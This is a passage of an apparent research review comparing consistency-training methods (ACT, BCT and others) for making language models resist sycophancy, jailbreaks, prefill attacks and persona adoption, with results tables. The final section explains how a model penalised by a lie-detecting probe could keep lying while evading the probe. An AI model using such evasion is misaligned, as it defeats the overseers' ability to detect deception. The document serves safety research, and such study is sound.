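| Random | All-to-one | 74.0 | 83.4 | 65.0 | 85.4 | 33.86 | 17.16 |
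| Random | Shuffled | 71.2 | 82.4 | 64.4 | 82.9 | 32.67 | 16.70 |
| Copied | None | 77.4 | 87.6 | 81.2 | 88.7 | 46.32 | 22.36 |
| Copied | Forward | 79.7 | 88.2 | 83.8 | 92.3 | 47.94 | 22.65 |
| Copied | Reverse | 79.2 | 88.1 | 83.2 | 89.6 | 48.45 | 21.57 |
| Copied | All-to-one | 79.4 | 87.6 | 82.8 | 91.4 | 47.10 | 21.89 |
| Copied | Shuffled | 79.3 | 87.5 | 82.6 | 90.7 | 48.18 | 22.04 |

With random starting weights, reverse matching raised MNLI accuracy by 6.1 points, compared with 9.3 for forward matching. All-to-one matching did better than either. On SST-2 with copied weights, forward matching added 3.6 points and reverse matching only 0.9, a larger difference relative to the gain. But on most tasks, using any matching at all mattered more than which layers were paired.

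DART is the exception. When the student started from random weights, every rule lowered its BLEU score by about 5 to 6 points, and Yu and colleagues suspect that matching caused overfitting. Every rule helped when the student started from copied weights.

For safety training, the most important comparison is between students that start from random weights and students that start from the teacher's weights. Forward matching improved the four accuracy scores by an average of 4.8 points with random weights, but by only 2.3 with the teacher's. On translation, the improvement shrank from 10.1 points to 0.3, and the other three rules scored below no matching when the student started with the teacher's weights. Copying the weights also helped more than any loss did, raising MNLI accuracy by 14.2 points without any matching.

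Safety fine-tuning starts from trained weights and keeps all the layers. Yu and colleagues' experiments with deeper students, which all started from copied weights, come closer to this case. The table shows how much matching changed the students' scores.

| Student's layers | MNLI, forward | MNLI, reverse | DART, forward | DART, reverse | WMT16, forward | WMT16, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
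| 3 | +2.3 | +1.8 | +1.62 | +2.13 | +0.29 | −0.79 |
| 6 | +1.4 | 0.0 | +1.57 | +1.57 | +0.09 | −0.61 |
| 9 | −0.1 | −1.0 | +1.61 | +0.96 | −0.21 | −0.77 |

On MNLI and in translation, the benefit of matching was gone with nine-layer students, and reverse matching did some harm. The benefit disappeared partly because the nine-layer student without matching was already within 0.3 points of its teacher on MNLI, which left little to gain. Results on DART again differed, with forward matching giving a steady gain of about 1.6 points.

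These results agree with those of Muralidharan and colleagues, whose pruned language models gained nothing from hidden-state losses if they kept most of their layers. But both studies measured how well a student recovers its teacher's ability, not how well training changes a model's behaviour.

Yu and colleagues explain the small effect of layer order by the angles between the targets. Let s be a student's hidden state, and a and b the hidden states of two teacher layers on the same input. A small step of size η from s towards a changes the squared distance to b by about

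−2η (a − s) · (b − s)

If the angle at the student's position s between the two teacher layers is acute, a small step towards one target also brings the student closer to the other. For example, if the student is at (0, 0) and the targets are at (4, 1) and (4, −1), the angle is 28°. Moving all the way to the first target reduces the student's distance to the second from 4.1 to 2. Yu and colleagues measured these angles on MNLI and on translation, and found them mostly acute for both kinds of starting weights.

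However, acute angles don't show that the teacher's layers are alike. If the student's state s and the two targets a and b are unrelated random vectors of equal length in a space with many dimensions, they are nearly at right angles to each other. Then (a − s) · (b − s) is about ‖s‖², and both differences have length of about √2 · ‖s‖. This gives a cosine of about 0.5 and an angle of about 60°, even though the targets are meaningless. Training a student to match fixed random vectors would show whether the teacher's layers offer anything more than random targets do.

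The explanation also applies only to a student that is still far from its targets. If the student in the example reaches (4, 0), the targets lie in opposite directions, so moving towards one takes it away from the other. A model in safety training starts close to its own earlier activations, or exactly at them with a retain loss. Matching the wrong layer should therefore harm it more than it harmed the three-layer students.

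### Evidence that the layer matters

The layers of a language model differ in how well their hidden states summarize text. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested the hidden states of each layer as text summaries on 32 tasks, such as sorting texts into groups. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one, with average gains of 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

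Skean and colleagues also measured how evenly a layer uses its available directions, using the entropy −Σ λ_i ln λ_i, where λ_i is the share of the activations' total squared size that lies along direction i. Two directions with equal shares give 0.69, while shares of 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.06. In models that predict the next token, this entropy dipped sharply in the middle layers. A squared distance at such a layer may therefore depend mostly on a few dominant directions, whether or not those matter for safety. However, they didn't compare training losses at different depths, so this is evidence only about what layers contain.

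Dhakal and colleagues did compare depths when they trained their 12-layer GPT-2 student. With different numbers of supervised middle layers, its average Rouge-L score was:

| Middle layers with a loss | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 17.56 | 20.62 | 20.20 | 20.00 | 20.04 | 21.12 | 20.60 |

Using a single layer at the midpoint gained 3.06 points, compared with 3.56 for the best setting. Adding more layers first lowered the score and then raised it, so differences of half a point may not mean much.

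They then kept the number at five and varied the position. The first row gives the scores with the output loss alone.

| Layers with a loss | Dolly | S-NI | UnNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2 | 17.9 | 21.4 |
| First five | 24.9 | 23.8 | 26.0 |
| Last five before the output | 25.1 | 23.8 | 26.8 |
| Five spread evenly | 25.2 | 24.3 | 27.9 |

The choice of layers mattered most on the UnNI instructions, where spreading them out scored 1.9 points higher than using the first five. Even there, all three choices were much better than supervising no intermediate layers. How far the gradient reached made little difference. Losses on the first five layers can train only those layers, while losses on the last five reach nearly the whole network, yet the scores differed by less than a point. This may be because the output loss trained all 12 layers in every case.

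The patching test behind ACT looks like stronger evidence for supervising many layers. Patching at layer 20 raised the rate of avoiding sycophancy from 49% to 65%, while patching at all layers raised it to 86%.

The gap between 65% and 86% may show only that layer 20, in a model with 26 layers, is too late to patch, not that one layer is too few. In the main test, Irpan and colleagues copied the activations at every prompt token, but not in the answer. If they did the same at layer 20, every later layer computed the same values for the prompt as in the plain run. Only the layers up to 20 still held activations from the wrapped prompt, and the answer's tokens could attend to the expert's opinion there. By the same logic, copying at one of the first layers would correct the prompt's activations in nearly every layer.

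A better reason for ACT to cover every layer is that its loss applies only to the tokens that the two prompts share at the end, while the added text stays in the context. Even if the activations on those tokens match perfectly at layer 5, layer 6 can attend to the expert's opinion again and reintroduce the difference. After training with a loss at all layers, Gemma 2 2B avoided sycophancy 64% of the time, compared with 86% under patching.

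Irpan and colleagues also tried updating only the second half of the layers. The model then avoided sycophancy 60.0% of the time instead of 64.0%, while its MMLU accuracy was 60.0% instead of 58.6%, a difference within the margins of error. They infer that sycophancy doesn't arise only in later layers. But freezing the first half also makes the loss terms there constant, because no trainable weight can affect them, so the experiment changed both which weights were trained and which loss terms contributed to the gradient.

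Before any training, patching could show at which layers a perfect match in activations would change the answer. A trainer could copy activations at one layer at a time, only at the tokens that ACT would supervise, and record how much sycophancy falls for each layer. This takes only forward passes, but it would not show whether training can produce such a match.

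## Whether the gains extend to new inputs

A consistency loss compares prompts the trainer has collected, but users and attackers will write new ones. Researchers in image recognition faced a similar problem when a classifier trained on photographs had to work on sketches. One of their main remedies was to train the classifier to produce matching hidden states for different kinds of images.

### Matching features across domains

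A domain is a source of data with its own style, such as photographs, sketches or paintings of the same objects. In domain generalization, the trainer has labelled images from several domains and wants a classifier that works on a new one. One family of methods trains the network until its features, the hidden states just below the classifier, have the same distribution in every training domain. CORAL, a method of this kind, matches two statistics. For domains a and b, the loss is

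L = L_label + λ · (‖μ_a − μ_b‖² + ‖C_a − C_b‖²)

where μ is the average feature vector in a domain and C is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair of features varies together. If a feature averages 5 on photographs and 1 on sketches, it adds 16 to the first distance, and training pulls the two averages together.

Matching the features can make the classifier worse, as Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, show with a one-dimensional example. They consider a trainer who has labels for a source domain but only unlabelled inputs from a target domain. Source inputs lie between −1 and 0, and target inputs between 1 and 2. The correct label is 1 for inputs between −0.5 and 1.5, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the network's features are the source inputs plus 1 and the target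 inputs minus 1:

| Input | Domain | Correct label | Feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | Source | 0 | 0.25 |
| −0.25 | Source | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1.25 | Target | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1.75 | Target | 0 | 0.75 |

Both sets of features now spread evenly between 0 and 1, so any distance between their distributions is zero. But the correct label for a feature of 0.25 is 0 in the source domain and 1 in the target domain. Any label a classifier gives it is right in one domain and wrong in the other, and the same holds for every other feature value. The two error rates therefore add up to 100%, and a classifier that is perfect on the source is wrong on the entire target. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) points out that someone training without target labels can't observe this kind of error.

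Identical feature distributions also cause errors when a class is more common in one domain than in the other. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) notes that they force the classifier to predict each class equally often in both domains. Suppose 50% of requests are harmful in one domain and 10% in the other. A classifier that flags the same share p of requests in both domains has error rates of at least |p − 0.5| and |p − 0.1|, which add up to at least 40 percentage points for any p.

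ACT avoids both failures on its training data because it matches pairs instead of distributions. The feature map in the example sends −0.75 and 1.25 to the same point, although their labels differ. ACT matches a wrapped prompt only with its own plain version, and the trainer can pick wrappers that don't change the right answer. Pairing also makes harmful requests equally common among wrapped and plain prompts. Neither safeguard guarantees anything for wrappers outside the training set.

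*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested whether matching helps in practice. It compared nine training methods, four of which match feature distributions, on seven image datasets, holding out one domain at a time for testing. The study tried 20 random settings per method and repeated everything three times, training 45,900 networks in total. Ordinary training on the pooled labels, with no matching term, reached state-of-the-art accuracy on every dataset.

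On four of the datasets, ordinary training also beat the best published results by 0.8 to 2.0 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mostly used a larger network than earlier researchers had, which probably explains part of that lead. They also criticize how earlier researchers chose settings such as λ. A trainer can't tune these settings on a domain that isn't available, and some researchers didn't explain how they chose them, so they may have tuned them on the test domain.

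*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports that later studies found the same pattern on WILDS, another collection of datasets, and in federated learning, where the training data stay on separate machines. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) cites the finding as its reason for testing models that take several kinds of input. If the pattern also holds for safety training, an equally well tuned output loss should do about as well on new inputs as a hidden-state loss.

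### BCT and ACT with separate tuning

Irpan and colleagues come close to this standard of comparison. They tried several learning rates for each method and chose the one with the best combined score for safety and helpfulness. For sycophancy, they trained on questions from three collections and tested on a fourth, MMLU. The test therefore used new questions with a familiar cue, a user's stated preference for a wrong answer. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model didn't pick the suggested answer, and its accuracy on MMLU without suggestions. The margin of error is about one point.

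| Model | Not sycophantic: before | ACT | BCT | MMLU: before | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 64.0 | 61.7 | 61.0 | 58.6 | 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 82.4 | 80.0 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 73.3 | 74.0 | 65.9 | 66.5 | 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 80.1 | 79.5 | 81.4 | 83.3 | 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 86.7 | 89.2 | 90.3 | 87.8 | 89.1 |

Averaged over the five models, each method improved the rate by about 10 points. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, ACT's gain was within the margin of error, and MMLU accuracy fell by 2.5 points. BCT improved the rate by 3.2 points on the same model, and MMLU accuracy fell by 1.2 points. Gemini had less room to improve, so this isn't clear evidence that ACT works worse on stronger models.

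Training with an output loss requires good target answers. When Irpan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, Gemini's MMLU accuracy dropped to 66.4%. BCT avoids this problem because the model generates its own targets, and ACT doesn't use target answers.

For jailbreaks, they trained each model on 830 to 1,330 attack prompts that it had answered despite refusing the plain version of the request. They measured attack success on two sets of harmful requests, ClearHarm and WildguardTest, and helpfulness on two sets of harmless requests that sound harmful. The table shows the average for each pair of sets.

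| Model | Attack success: before | ACT | BCT | Harmless answered: before | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 46.8% | 19.4% | 9.5% | 82.5% | 81.6% | 79.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 57.9% | 19.1% | 10.5% | 83.9% | 85.4% | 81.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% | 57.8% | 27.0% | 93.8% | 94.8% | 89.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.0% | 47.5% | 14.7% | 95.1% | 97.1% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.5% | 38.1% | 5.7% | 93.8% | 88.3% | 75.5% |

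BCT prevented more attacks than ACT on every model. ACT removed more than half of the successful attacks on the two Gemma 2 models, but only 18% to 34% on the newer models. But after ACT, the Gemma models answered harmless requests about as often as before. Gemini answered fewer, though the drop could be chance, since the two harmless sets together contain only 191 requests. BCT made Gemini refuse far more harmless requests.

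Irpan and colleagues plotted all their Gemini runs and found that some BCT settings gave milder protection with fewer refusals, whereas it was hard to reduce attack success much with ACT at any setting. The difference therefore isn't simply that BCT trades more helpfulness for safety. They suggest that after ACT the model rarely mistakes harmless requests for harmful ones but misses many harmful ones. ACT also constrained the style of the answers less. Gemini tended to refuse outright after BCT, while after ACT it more often kept up a role-play and left out the dangerous details.

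These results fit the domain generalization precedent, since the output loss did as well as the hidden-state loss on sycophancy and better on jailbreaks. But they don't show how well either method handles new kinds of attack, because the jailbreak tests mix attack types from training with unfamiliar ones and the paper reports a single figure for both.

### New cues for the same fault

*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* tests models on both the cue used in training and new cues. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT OSS 20B were trained on questions that came with an argument for a wrong answer. They were then tested on very hard questions from Humanity's Last Exam, with that cue and five others, such as worked examples with wrong answers. BCT made both models follow the training cue less. On average, it also made Llama, but not GPT OSS, follow the five new cues less. GPT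 OSS followed one new cue, the only cue that spanned several turns of conversation, more often than before.

The paper's own method, RMCT, uses reinforcement learning to match only how often the model gives the suggested answer with and without the cue. It had less effect than BCT on the training cue but helped both models on new cues. Matching an entire response may therefore tie the training more closely to the form of the training prompts. RMCT also works on outputs, so the experiment provides no evidence about ACT.

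Gautam and colleagues compared BCT and ACT with their two new losses on five models. They trained for one pass through 4,000 sycophancy prompts and measured how much more often a model chose an answer when the prompt suggested it. The table gives this increase, in percentage points, on held-out questions.

| Model | Before | BCT | ACT | AttCT | MLPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.6 | 41.8 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 10.4 |
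| Gemma 3 27B | 26.7 | 17.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3 | 12.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 25.2 | 13.3 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 30.9 | 33.1 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 8.6 |

ACT and AttCT nearly eliminated the effect, and MLPCT removed most of it. AttCT's success supports the idea behind attention transfer, that matching a well-chosen summary of the activations can be enough. In these prompts, moving attention away from the user's suggestion seems to correct most of the error, as expected.

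The gains were much smaller on a different test. Anthropic's sycophancy test, which includes political and philosophical questions, measures how often a model agrees with the user. A score of 50% would mean no sycophancy. The five models averaged 90% before training, 80% after ACT and 84% after AttCT or MLPCT. They averaged 79% after BCT, mostly because Gemma 3 27B fell from 92% to 46%. The other four models averaged 90% before BCT and 88% after.

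Li and colleagues found the same pattern with attention distillation in vision transformers. This pattern counts against a simple reading of Romero and colleagues' claim that hidden-state losses regularize. A regularizer should help most on inputs unlike those in training, but here the hidden-state losses had their largest advantage on questions much like the training ones.

BCT's weak results in the table conflict with those of Irpan and colleagues, who found BCT and ACT equally good on the same Gemma 3 models. Tuning may explain much of the disagreement. Gautam and colleagues ran extensive sweeps for their two new losses, and if they tuned BCT less, the comparison is biased towards the hidden-state losses.

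One of those sweeps shows how sensitive such comparisons are. With a cosine distance, MLPCT cut Gemma 3 4B's sycophancy by 87%. With the mean squared distance between vectors scaled to length 1, it cut sycophancy by only 33%. Gautam and colleagues blame the scaling for removing useful differences in size, but the cosine ignores size too. For two vectors a and b of length 1,

‖a − b‖² = 2(1 − cos(a, b))

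so the two losses differ only by a constant factor. Taking the mean over thousands of MLP entries makes the squared distance thousands of times smaller. An optimizer such as Adam cancels a constant factor only while the gradients stay well above a small number that protects it from dividing by zero. The weaker result may therefore reflect too little training, not a worse distance.

### A jailbreak comparison close to the baseline

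Gautam and colleagues describe large gains from AttCT against jailbreaks. These are the average attack success rates over their five models, calculated from the results for each model:

| Test set | Before | BCT | MLPCT | AttCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClearHarm | 35.4% | 36.2% | 37.0% | 27.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 23.4% | 22.6% | 23.6% | 16.4% |
| WildJailbreak | 22.8% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |

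BCT and MLPCT made no clear difference. AttCT did better on average on two of the three sets, but the averages combine opposite effects on different models. On ClearHarm, it lowered attack success from 51% to 23% for Gemma 3 4B but raised it from 6% to 27% for Qwen3 4B, which had refused almost everything.

After AttCT, all five models had similar rates on each test set. On ClearHarm, for example, the rates ranged from 6% to 51% before training and from 23% to 31% after. Training a model to ignore wrappers should not have changed Qwen3 4B's refusals. AttCT seems to have changed how readily the models refuse in general.

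We can't conclude anything about ACT from this experiment. Gautam and colleagues say in a note to their detailed results that they didn't test ACT on jailbreaks, but their summary lists ACT scores identical to BCT's on all three sets.

BCT's failure is surprising, because Irpan and colleagues' version cut attack success on ClearHarm from 76.4% to 11.0% on Gemma 3 27B, where Gautam and colleagues measured 49% before and 51% after. The amount of training data may matter. Gautam and colleagues kept only prompts that the model refused in plain form and answered in at least one wrapped form, which left 65 to 175 prompts per model. Irpan and colleagues' experiment, which used more data and separate tuning, is the better guide to what BCT can achieve.

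### Faults that develop in the response

BCT had a clearer advantage in three cases where the fault comes from something other than the wording around a single request. One is the prefill attack, in which the beginning of the model's response is written in advance. The table shows how many percentage points these prefills added to the rate of harmful compliance on 50 new request-prefill pairs.

| | No training | ACT | AttCT | BCT | MLPCT with BCT |
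|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52 | 50 | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36 | 80 | 36 | 0 | 0 |

MLPCT got its perfect score in combination with BCT, so the score isn't evidence for the hidden-state loss. The BCT used here also benefited from training the model, at every position of the prefill, to predict the first word it would have used in its own answer, and from a small added loss on written refusals. ACT wasn't trained on any refusals.

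ACT's result on Gemma needs another explanation. Because a prefill comes after the request, the loss should be zero and the weights should not change. Yet the attacks became far more effective, and ACT also lowered Llama's MMLU accuracy from 59.4% to 50.6%. The optimizer could have amplified rounding errors and moved the weights in an arbitrary direction, as it may in the first steps of RR.

Another case is persona adoption. A prompt lists up to 32 harmless facts about a historical or fictional figure, such as a birthplace and a favourite food, and the model begins to answer as that figure. Gautam and colleagues trained a Gemma model with 27 billion weights on facts about Hitler and tested it on 44 figures. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment. With all 32 facts in the prompt, the averages were:

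| | Took on a harmful identity | Alignment, harmful figures | Alignment, benign figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 93% | 11 | 90 |
| BCT | 0% | 100 | 100 |
| MLPCT | 0% | 100 | 60 |
| AttCT | 49% | 49 | 98 |
| ACT | 39% | 69 | 96 |

BCT transferred completely from one figure to the 43 others, and it did just as well when the training facts described Gandhi. The model evidently learned to ignore biographical facts in general. However, the four test questions also appeared in the training data, so the experiment did not test transfer to new questions. MLPCT suppressed the identities equally well but damaged the answers for benign figures.

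In the remaining case, frustration, a user rejected Gemma 3 27B's answers for 20 turns, and a language model rated the distress in the replies from 0 to 10. The table gives the percentage of replies rated 5 or higher at the last turn, for open-ended requests and for math puzzles. The control is ordinary fine-tuning on general instructions.

| | No training | Control | BCT | ACT | AttCT | MLPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
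| Open-ended requests | 62.4 | 78.4 | 0.0 | 89.6 | 84.8 | 88.8 |
| Puzzles | 89.3 | 46.7 | 0.0 | 86.7 | 90.7 | 94.7 |

The three hidden-state losses made distress more common on open-ended requests. The control did too, so part of the rise may not be specific to these losses. On the puzzles, the three losses left final rates close to the untrained model's, but the average rating over all 20 turns rose from 4.5 to between 5.3 and 6.1.

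Gautam and colleagues attribute the failure to the target. The hidden-state losses covered the question, the latest answer and the latest rejection, but the plain prompt contained only the question, so most of the supervised tokens had no proper counterpart to match. Late in REPA's training, the target also lacked something the model needed.

Gautam and colleagues also used BCT on models that gave harmful answers only when given a particular system prompt from their training. BCT reduced the share of harmful answers under this prompt from 29–40% to almost zero. In the models trained on advice about extreme sports, the effect extended to reworded and indirect versions of the prompt, which produced harmful answers at most 3% of the time. The experiment didn't include the hidden-state losses.

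### Transfer between problems

Gautam and colleagues tested three versions of Gemma 3 27B on four problems to see whether training against one problem helps with others. Lower is better in every column. Sycophancy scores are relative to the untrained model, and frustration scores are average distress ratings on puzzles.

| Training | Sycophancy | ClearHarm attack success | Frustration | Prefill effect |
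|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| MLPCT on sycophancy | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| BCT on jailbreaks | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| BCT on frustration | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

They conclude that transfer is common and can go either way, but three of the four columns conflict with results elsewhere in the paper:

- The prefill effect for untrained Gemma 3 27B is 0.36 in the main prefill experiment, and 0.52 is the figure for Llama. Against a baseline of 0.36, neither MLPCT nor jailbreak training brought a real improvement.
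- The 0.87 after frustration training is an attack success rate here, but the detailed results list 0.87 as the share of harmful requests that the same model refused. Depending on which is right, the training either badly weakened the model's refusals or greatly strengthened them.
- The sycophancy score of 0.04 for MLPCT equals the increase of 3.9 points in the earlier table, not its ratio to the starting value, which would be about 0.15. If the 0.42 is also an increase and not a ratio, jailbreak training made sycophancy worse.

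The frustration results don't have this conflict. Training on jailbreaks with BCT lowered the frustration rating from 4.50 to 0.81, almost as far as training on frustration itself did. But it hadn't reduced jailbreaks, so the drop can't be due to resistance to attacks. A general change in the tone of the replies is a more likely cause. Training on sycophancy with MLPCT raised the rating, in line with the other hidden-state results on frustration.

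BCT's effects can also turn harmful when the format of the persona attack changes. Gautam and colleagues gave the frustration-trained models facts about five harmful figures, either before or after the question. BCT raised the average alignment score from 52.6 to 62.5 when the facts came first, but lowered it from 77.8 to 48.0 when they came after the question. In the latter format, models trained with the three hidden-state losses stayed within 3 points of the untrained model. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the BCT model had learned to cooperate calmly with whatever the user asks, including a request to play a role. An output loss that changes a model's general behaviour can affect a wider range of inputs than a hidden-state loss, for better or worse.

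### A shared direction for the hidden-state losses

ACT, AttCT and MLPCT had such similar strengths and weaknesses that they may change the model in the same way. Gautam and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 4B with 300 sycophancy prompts. For each method, they recorded the activations at the last prompt token before and after training and averaged the difference:

Δ = mean over prompts of (h_trained − h_original)

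If two methods have the same effect, their Δ vectors point in the same direction. In layer 13, the average cosine between the three hidden-state methods was 0.75 in the attention output and 0.79 in the MLP output. BCT's cosine with them was near zero in that layer, and between −0.22 and −0.45 in the MLP output of layer 28. Ordinary fine-tuning produced much less similar directions, so the agreement isn't a side effect of fine-tuning in general.

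They also found that a simple linear formula predicts the change in the MLP output from the change in the attention output, but the formula failed for ordinary fine-tuning. They pushed the original model along each method's direction, then removed the resulting change from the residual stream at a later layer. This cancelled nearly all of the effect, for BCT as well as for the others. They therefore describe the residual stream as the shared pathway of all four methods.

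The last test is weak evidence for anything specific to these methods. Every block acts on later layers through the residual stream, so removing the change from the stream should cancel the effect of almost any intervention. Copying a single layer-26 activation from the ACT model into the original recovered 78% of the accuracy gain on selected prompts, which is also not very surprising, because late activations at the last prompt token largely determine the answer. The agreement between the directions is more informative, because the three losses compare different quantities.

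The contrast with BCT is harder to interpret because BCT had barely lowered sycophancy on Gemma 3 4B, from 43.6 to 41.8 points. The direction it produced might look different after successful training. However, BCT did work on the same model in Irpan and colleagues' experiments, and there too it changed the activations differently from ACT.

If the three hidden-state losses make nearly the same change, combining them should add little. Gautam and colleagues combined the two best losses for each of three models, by alternating between them or applying one after the other, and found no consistent improvement over the better loss alone. Combining two different kinds of change could be more useful, but it didn't help in the one direct test. Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini with ACT and BCT together, and 6.6% of jailbreaks succeeded, compared with 5.7% after BCT alone. They suspect that BCT's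 gradient dominated ACT's, whose weight was 10,000 times smaller, so the test is weak evidence about a better balanced combination.

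## How a network can meet the loss without the intended change

A model can bring a hidden-state loss close to zero and still behave as before if the behaviour depends on layers, token positions or inputs that the loss doesn't compare. ACT, for example, skips the added text and has nothing to compare on a prefilled answer.

### Students that don't match their teachers

Distillation leaves a similar gap even when no attacker is involved. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues measured a student's accuracy separately from its fidelity, which is how closely its predictions match the teacher's. Their simplest measure of fidelity is the share of test images that both networks assign to the same class. Two accurate networks agree often even if neither learned from the other. If one is right on 75% of images and the other on 95%, they agree on at least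 70%. Stanton and colleagues therefore also trained students on a different teacher, and these students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own students did.

On handwritten digits, a student with the same architecture as its teacher agreed with it on over 99% of test images. On CIFAR-100, a 56-layer ResNet student agreed with a teacher of the same architecture on less than 80%, even with many generated images added to the training set. The ResNet student had enough capacity to match its teacher, because it would agree on every image if it had the teacher's weights.

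The student failed to match its teacher even on the training images. In a simpler experiment with a 20-layer ResNet, agreement on these images was 79% after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then started the student partway between random weights and the teacher's final weights:

θ_student = λ · θ_teacher + (1 − λ) · θ_random

Training still ended far from a match when λ was 0.25 or below, but agreement rose to nearly 100% when λ was 0.375 or above. The main obstacle was therefore optimization, because training reached the teacher's solution only when the student started close enough to it.

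Safety training usually starts from the teacher's weights (λ = 1), which largely removes this obstacle, but a close match on training data still does not reliably predict a close match on new inputs. When Stanton and colleagues tried different alterations to the training images, the heaviest ones gave the lowest agreement between student and teacher in training, but better agreement on test images than some milder ones.

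They also gave students the teacher's initial weights, from before its training. The similarity of activations at the first of three stages rose from 0.939 to 0.951 on a scale from 0 to 1, while agreement on test images stayed at 77%. The rise is small enough to be chance, so this is only weak evidence that hidden states can become more alike without any change in predictions.

Researchers disagree about how much fidelity matters for accuracy. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports a strong correlation between fidelity and gains from distillation on small datasets, although no student fully matched its teacher. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) finds only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between agreement and performance in language models. For compression, a mismatch can be harmless or even useful, since a student can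 beat its teacher only by differing from it. In safety training, attackers look for the inputs on which the match fails, so average agreement is a poor measure of the risk.

### A defence that supervised hidden layers

Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, used hidden-state losses against adversarial images, which contain small changes chosen to make a classifier fail. They argued that such changes work because images of different classes have similar features, and that training should move the classes apart. For an image with features f and correct class y, their loss is

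L_PC = ‖f − w_y‖ − (1/(k − 1)) · Σ_{j≠y} (‖f − w_j‖ + ‖w_y − w_j‖)

where k is the number of classes and w_j is a trainable "prototype" for class j. The first term pulls the features towards the right prototype. The others push them away from the wrong prototypes and push the prototypes away from each other. Mustafa and colleagues applied this loss at three depths of a 110-layer ResNet and added it to the usual cross-entropy.

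They reported these accuracies on CIFAR-10, and the last column shows accuracy under their strongest attack. In adversarial training, the network also trains on attacked images.

| Training | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 90.80% | 0.01% |
| With the hidden-layer loss | 90.45% | 27.2% |
| With the hidden-layer loss and adversarial training | 91.89% | 46.7% |

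The depth at which the loss was applied mattered. When it was applied only at the first layer, accuracy on unaltered images fell to 74.30% and accuracy on attacked images did not improve, which is consistent with the information loss that early classifiers can cause. Mustafa and colleagues also looked for known signs that a defence only makes attacks harder to find, and saw none.

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) then tested 49 models from recent papers with one standard set of attacks. Almost none of the protection reported for the network of Mustafa and colleagues was real. Its reported accuracy on attacked images was 32.32%, but the retest measured 0.28%, or 28 of 10,000 images. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 89.16%. These figures don't match either defended network in the table above, so the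 retest doesn't show how each version would have fared.

The loss allows such a failure. The argument for the loss requires the distance between classes to be more than twice the distance that an attack can move an image's features, but the loss measures only the first distance. Suppose two classes have prototypes 6 apart, and an image's features lie 1 from the right prototype and 5 from the wrong one. The loss is 1 − (5 + 6) = −10. If training makes all features and prototypes ten times as large, the loss falls to −100. An attack then also moves the features ten times as far, and choosing the nearest prototype gives the same answers as before. This may not be what happened in the actual network.

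Targeting hidden layers can work. In Croce and Hein's tests, a method by Kumari and colleagues that targets the hidden layers of adversarially trained networks reached 49.12% accuracy, below the reported 53.04%. Standard adversarial training, which puts an output loss on attacked images, reached 44.04%, below the reported 47.04%. Accuracy was lower than reported for 48 of the 49 models, and more than 10 points lower for 13 of them. Circuit breakers in language models also proved less robust under stronger later tests than first reported.

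### Training on a probe's verdict

A probe can sometimes detect what a reader of the text can't, such as whether the model is lying. If training penalizes the model whenever the probe detects deception, the model can lower the penalty either by becoming honest or by lying in a way the probe misses.

Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, h₁ and h₂. A probe estimates the probability of a lie as sigmoid(h₁), while the later layers depend only on the sum h₁ + h₂. If training moves the hidden state from (2, 0) to (−2, 4), the probe's estimate drops from 0.88 to 0.12, but the sum is still 2, so the model still lies.

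Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied a less direct use of a probe. They built 65,000 examples in which an assistant can answer a question truthfully or with a lie that the conversation contradicts. Their lie detector was a linear probe on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They assumed that low-cost human labellers prefer the lie unless the detector flags it. An undetected lie earned a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1, and a detected lie −1.

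The detector only helped to label the data, and it read the original model's activations, not those of the model being trained. The shift from (2, 0) to (−2, 4) would therefore not help the trained model evade the detector. The model could do that only by wording its lies differently.

The study compared two training methods, GRPO and DPO. In GRPO, the model generates several answers to each prompt, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. In DPO, the model learns from fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so it can't try out new answers. The table gives the results for three trained models on 100 prompts.

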